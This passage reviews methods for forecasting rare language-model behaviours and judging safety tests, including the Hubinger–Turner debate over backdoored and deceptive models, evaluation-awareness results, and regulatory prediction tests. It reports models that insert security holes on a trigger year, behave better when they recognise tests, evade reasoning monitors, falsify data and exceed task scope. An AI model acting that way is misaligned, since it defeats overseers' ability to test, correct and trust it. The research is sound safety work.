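In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether at least one prompt would produce such replies more than half the time. It also did well at forecasting how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions. A model might act differently in open-ended work.

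These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a known danger needs more attention, but they are too rough to certify that a model is safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the larger sets of prompts were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples. The researchers expect the straight line on their logarithmic graph to extend to billions of prompts. But going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

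The sample and the larger set also came from the same source. The method works only if some prompts in the sample come close to producing the behaviour. For the model that inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a sample of prompts that all gave the year as 2023 might contain no such prompts. The ten highest scores would then not help predict what happens when the year changes.

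*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast for 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings. The researchers used a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk in the rest, and the forecasts were reliable. However, a random split puts some wordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the test gives little evidence of how reliable the forecasts would be for new kinds of request.

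Another approach is to estimate a rare event's probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from forecasting how risk grows with use. The usual technique is to collect more of the risky cases than normal use would contain, then correct for the excess. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user who claims to be a police officer. If a tester collects 1,000 of these conversations and the chatbot leaks an address in 20 of them, such leaks happen in about one conversation in 500,000. Ordinary sampling would need 500,000 conversations, on average, to find one.

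The tester has to know which cases are risky, or have a program search for them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a program that searches for cases where a model uses far too much computing power, then estimates how often they would occur under ordinary prompts. The program worked on 12 language models. But no method of this kind can estimate the rate of a behaviour that nobody has thought to define.

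### The exchange between Hubinger and Turner

Turner's proposal to make developers predict next-token probabilities led to a dispute about whether any success on a sample is evidence of safety. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already considered such tests in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He sees their appeal, because whether a model will one day turn against people is a question about its future behaviour. But he doubts that success in predicting the cases people can test carries over to predicting whether a model will turn against them.

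Some cases are impossible to test. Hubinger calls this an "RSA-2048-style" problem, after a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A model could in theory behave well until a prompt contains the number's two prime factors. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but testers could not write the prompt because they do not know them. Turner replied that he did not expect training to produce such a model, though he knew the example was not meant to be realistic. A much simpler trigger can also go untested if testers do not think of it, as the model triggered by the year 2024 shows.

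Hubinger also argued that people could predict a model well without understanding it, by getting very good at guessing what comes next in web text, which is what language models learn to do. Turner thought this would work only up to some level of precision. A tester can check how much knowledge of web text helps by giving the same test to people who know web text well but have never studied the model. If the developers do no better than this group, Hubinger's objection applies in full. If they do much better, they know something specific about the model, though not necessarily anything about its dangerous behaviour.

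Developers could also train a similar model and watch what it does. Turner's rules excluded this shortcut, because they allowed developers to use another AI system only if they could predict that system too. The shortcut may also fail where people most need it, because models trained on the same data can learn different rules, as they did with the strings of brackets.

Hubinger then described a superintelligent model that has a hidden goal and predicts web text only because doing so serves that goal. Developers who assumed it was a perfect predictor of web text would correctly predict its behaviour on every prompt they could sample. But once the model recognised a good opportunity to act against them, it would do something they had not foreseen.

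Turner answered that he had been talking about models people are likely to build. Under his proposal, developers would predict the behaviour of a series of gradually stronger models throughout each one's training, so they would not suddenly face a superintelligence. They would then be more likely to notice early signs of deception, but only if weaker models show such signs on the test prompts.

He also suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internal structure, even while it is pretending, though he did not know how much. In principle, they may reveal nothing about the part that matters. For example, two programs could be identical except that one has an extra instruction for prompts containing a secret phrase. They would give exactly the same probabilities on all other prompts, so even perfect predictions on those prompts could not show which program is running.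 In a trained network, a hidden behaviour may share parameters with ordinary ones and so affect the probabilities on other prompts, but this is not guaranteed. Turner accepted that several different algorithms could fit the same predictions within the permitted error, and that 200 sets of probabilities might be too few to tell them apart.

His best suggestion was to demand predictions about edited networks. Developers would have to predict the model's output after someone switches off certain attention heads or copies activations from one prompt into another. Knowledge of web text would help little here, so this is a stricter test of whether people understand the internals. But testers can try only some of the possible edits on some of the possible inputs, and the bracket experiment showed that the results may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

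Hubinger insisted that a guess about which models are realistic was too weak a basis for declaring a model safe. Turner agreed after thinking it over. He stopped calling the test sufficient and described it as one evaluation among many. That is the right conclusion even for people who think deceptive models are unlikely, because the argument requires only that a model's behaviour depends on something missing from the sample. The model triggered by the year 2024 met that condition without being deceptive.

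Hubinger wants developers to show that they understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He admits that nobody knows how to test this. One of his ideas is to ask developers to remove a behaviour only by deleting training data. Success would show that they know what the model learned from which examples, but retraining a large model for every attempt would be too expensive. Another is to require them to explain every failure after it happens, which would help only if the early failures are mild enough to survive.

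### When the model recognises the test

Hubinger's imagined model behaves differently when it has an opportunity to act against people. Existing models can tell many tests from ordinary use, even though they are not superintelligent. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond in real conversations, in simulated ones that began with real users' messages, and in standard tests. They then gave each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test.

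| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems | 100% | 0% |

The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 per cent of its reasoning, although its copy could identify every transcript as a test. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, but being able to spot a test when asked doesn't prove that the model noticed it while working.

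More recent models often mention tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning-length setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because Apollo had little time for testing.

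The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test. That assumption is sensible for planning safeguards, but more signs of awareness do not show that a model recognises every test, and tests that start from real conversations are much harder to recognise.

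There is also evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its good results.

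The more test conversations a model recognises as tests, the less a successful prediction shows. Suppose one predictor says that a chatbot always refuses to reveal addresses, and another says that it does so only when it recognises a test and leaks them in 5 per cent of other conversations. If the chatbot recognises all 300 test conversations, both predict 300 refusals, so a perfect result cannot show which of them is right. If it fails to recognise 150, the chance of seeing no leaks is only about 1 in 2,200 if the second predictor is right. A test can therefore still provide strong evidence when the model recognises half the conversations, provided the tester knows that it did not recognise the other half.

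Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra went beyond the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Its actions included trying to get malicious code into other people's software. AISI notes that if Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly infers that they are simulated, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. But other models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

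Turner's idea of predicting edited networks could help here. A predictor who says a model behaves well for reasons unrelated to being tested should also predict that suppressing its recognition of tests won't change that behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that prediction would have been wrong in some cases.

### Chan's test for developers

A regulator could use prediction tests to find out whether a developer's own safety tests are a good guide to how its model behaves. Chan describes how this might work in an imagined system of licences for high-risk models. The developer submits a model and the results of its safety tests. The regulator prepares new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. For example, if the first tests covered some chemical weapons, the new ones could cover others. The developer receives a description of the new tests and must predict whether the model will succeed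 at each one. The developer does this under supervision, so that nobody can run the tests first. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results.

The amount of information the developer gets affects what the test measures. A developer who gets full details of every test may be able to judge each task's difficulty without knowing much about the model, but if the description is vague, even someone who understands the model well may be unable to predict the results. Chan suggests experimenting with how much information, time, computing power and access to the model the developer gets.

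Chan proposes setting the pass mark with a control group of experts who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. Suppose the developer predicts 82 of 100 results correctly and the control group predicts 78. If their mistakes are independent, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 11 percentage points, so the developer has not shown any special knowledge.

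Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers have a reason to exaggerate. If a developer loses nine points for missing a dangerous ability and one for a false alarm, it will score best on average by predicting that the model has the ability whenever the chance is above 10 per cent. Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as the answers, or penalising consistent overestimates. A simpler solution is to ask for probabilities and score them with the logarithmic penalty described earlier, which rewards honesty. The regulator can then allow for the greater harm from missed dangers when deciding whether to grant the licence.

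Chan is unsure whether testing developers' predictions is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its tests are a good guide could run more of them. If the new tests also suggest the model is safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. Predictions might also be equally poor for all developers and models, in which case there would be little point in testing them for each one.

More tests are better than predictions if they can cover the situations that matter; otherwise, predictions are more useful. Suppose two developers run the same 500 tests and both models pass, but one developer correctly predicted nearly every result and the other was wrong about 150. The second has less reason to trust its expectations about situations that neither has tested. Developers who are going to run the tests anyway can write down their predictions first with almost no extra work, so Chan's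 doubt applies mainly to the supervised version, with its hidden tests and control group.

### Forecasts by a laboratory

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They also registered three hypotheses in advance. The results did not support one of these, that the forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. This shows why people should write down predictions beforehand, since the researchers could otherwise have reported only the comparisons that came out well.

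The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

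OpenAI says it has used such simulations to inform decisions about releasing models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI runs the new model to make its forecasts, whereas Chan wants to know what people can predict without running the tests. OpenAI also chooses the categories, grades the results, and compares the forecasts with simple statistical rules instead of a control group of experts. Its forecasts therefore show how well one measurement carries over to real use, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone understands the model.

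An outside auditor could use public data to publish rough forecasts before a release, but would need the developer's data afterwards to check them. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.
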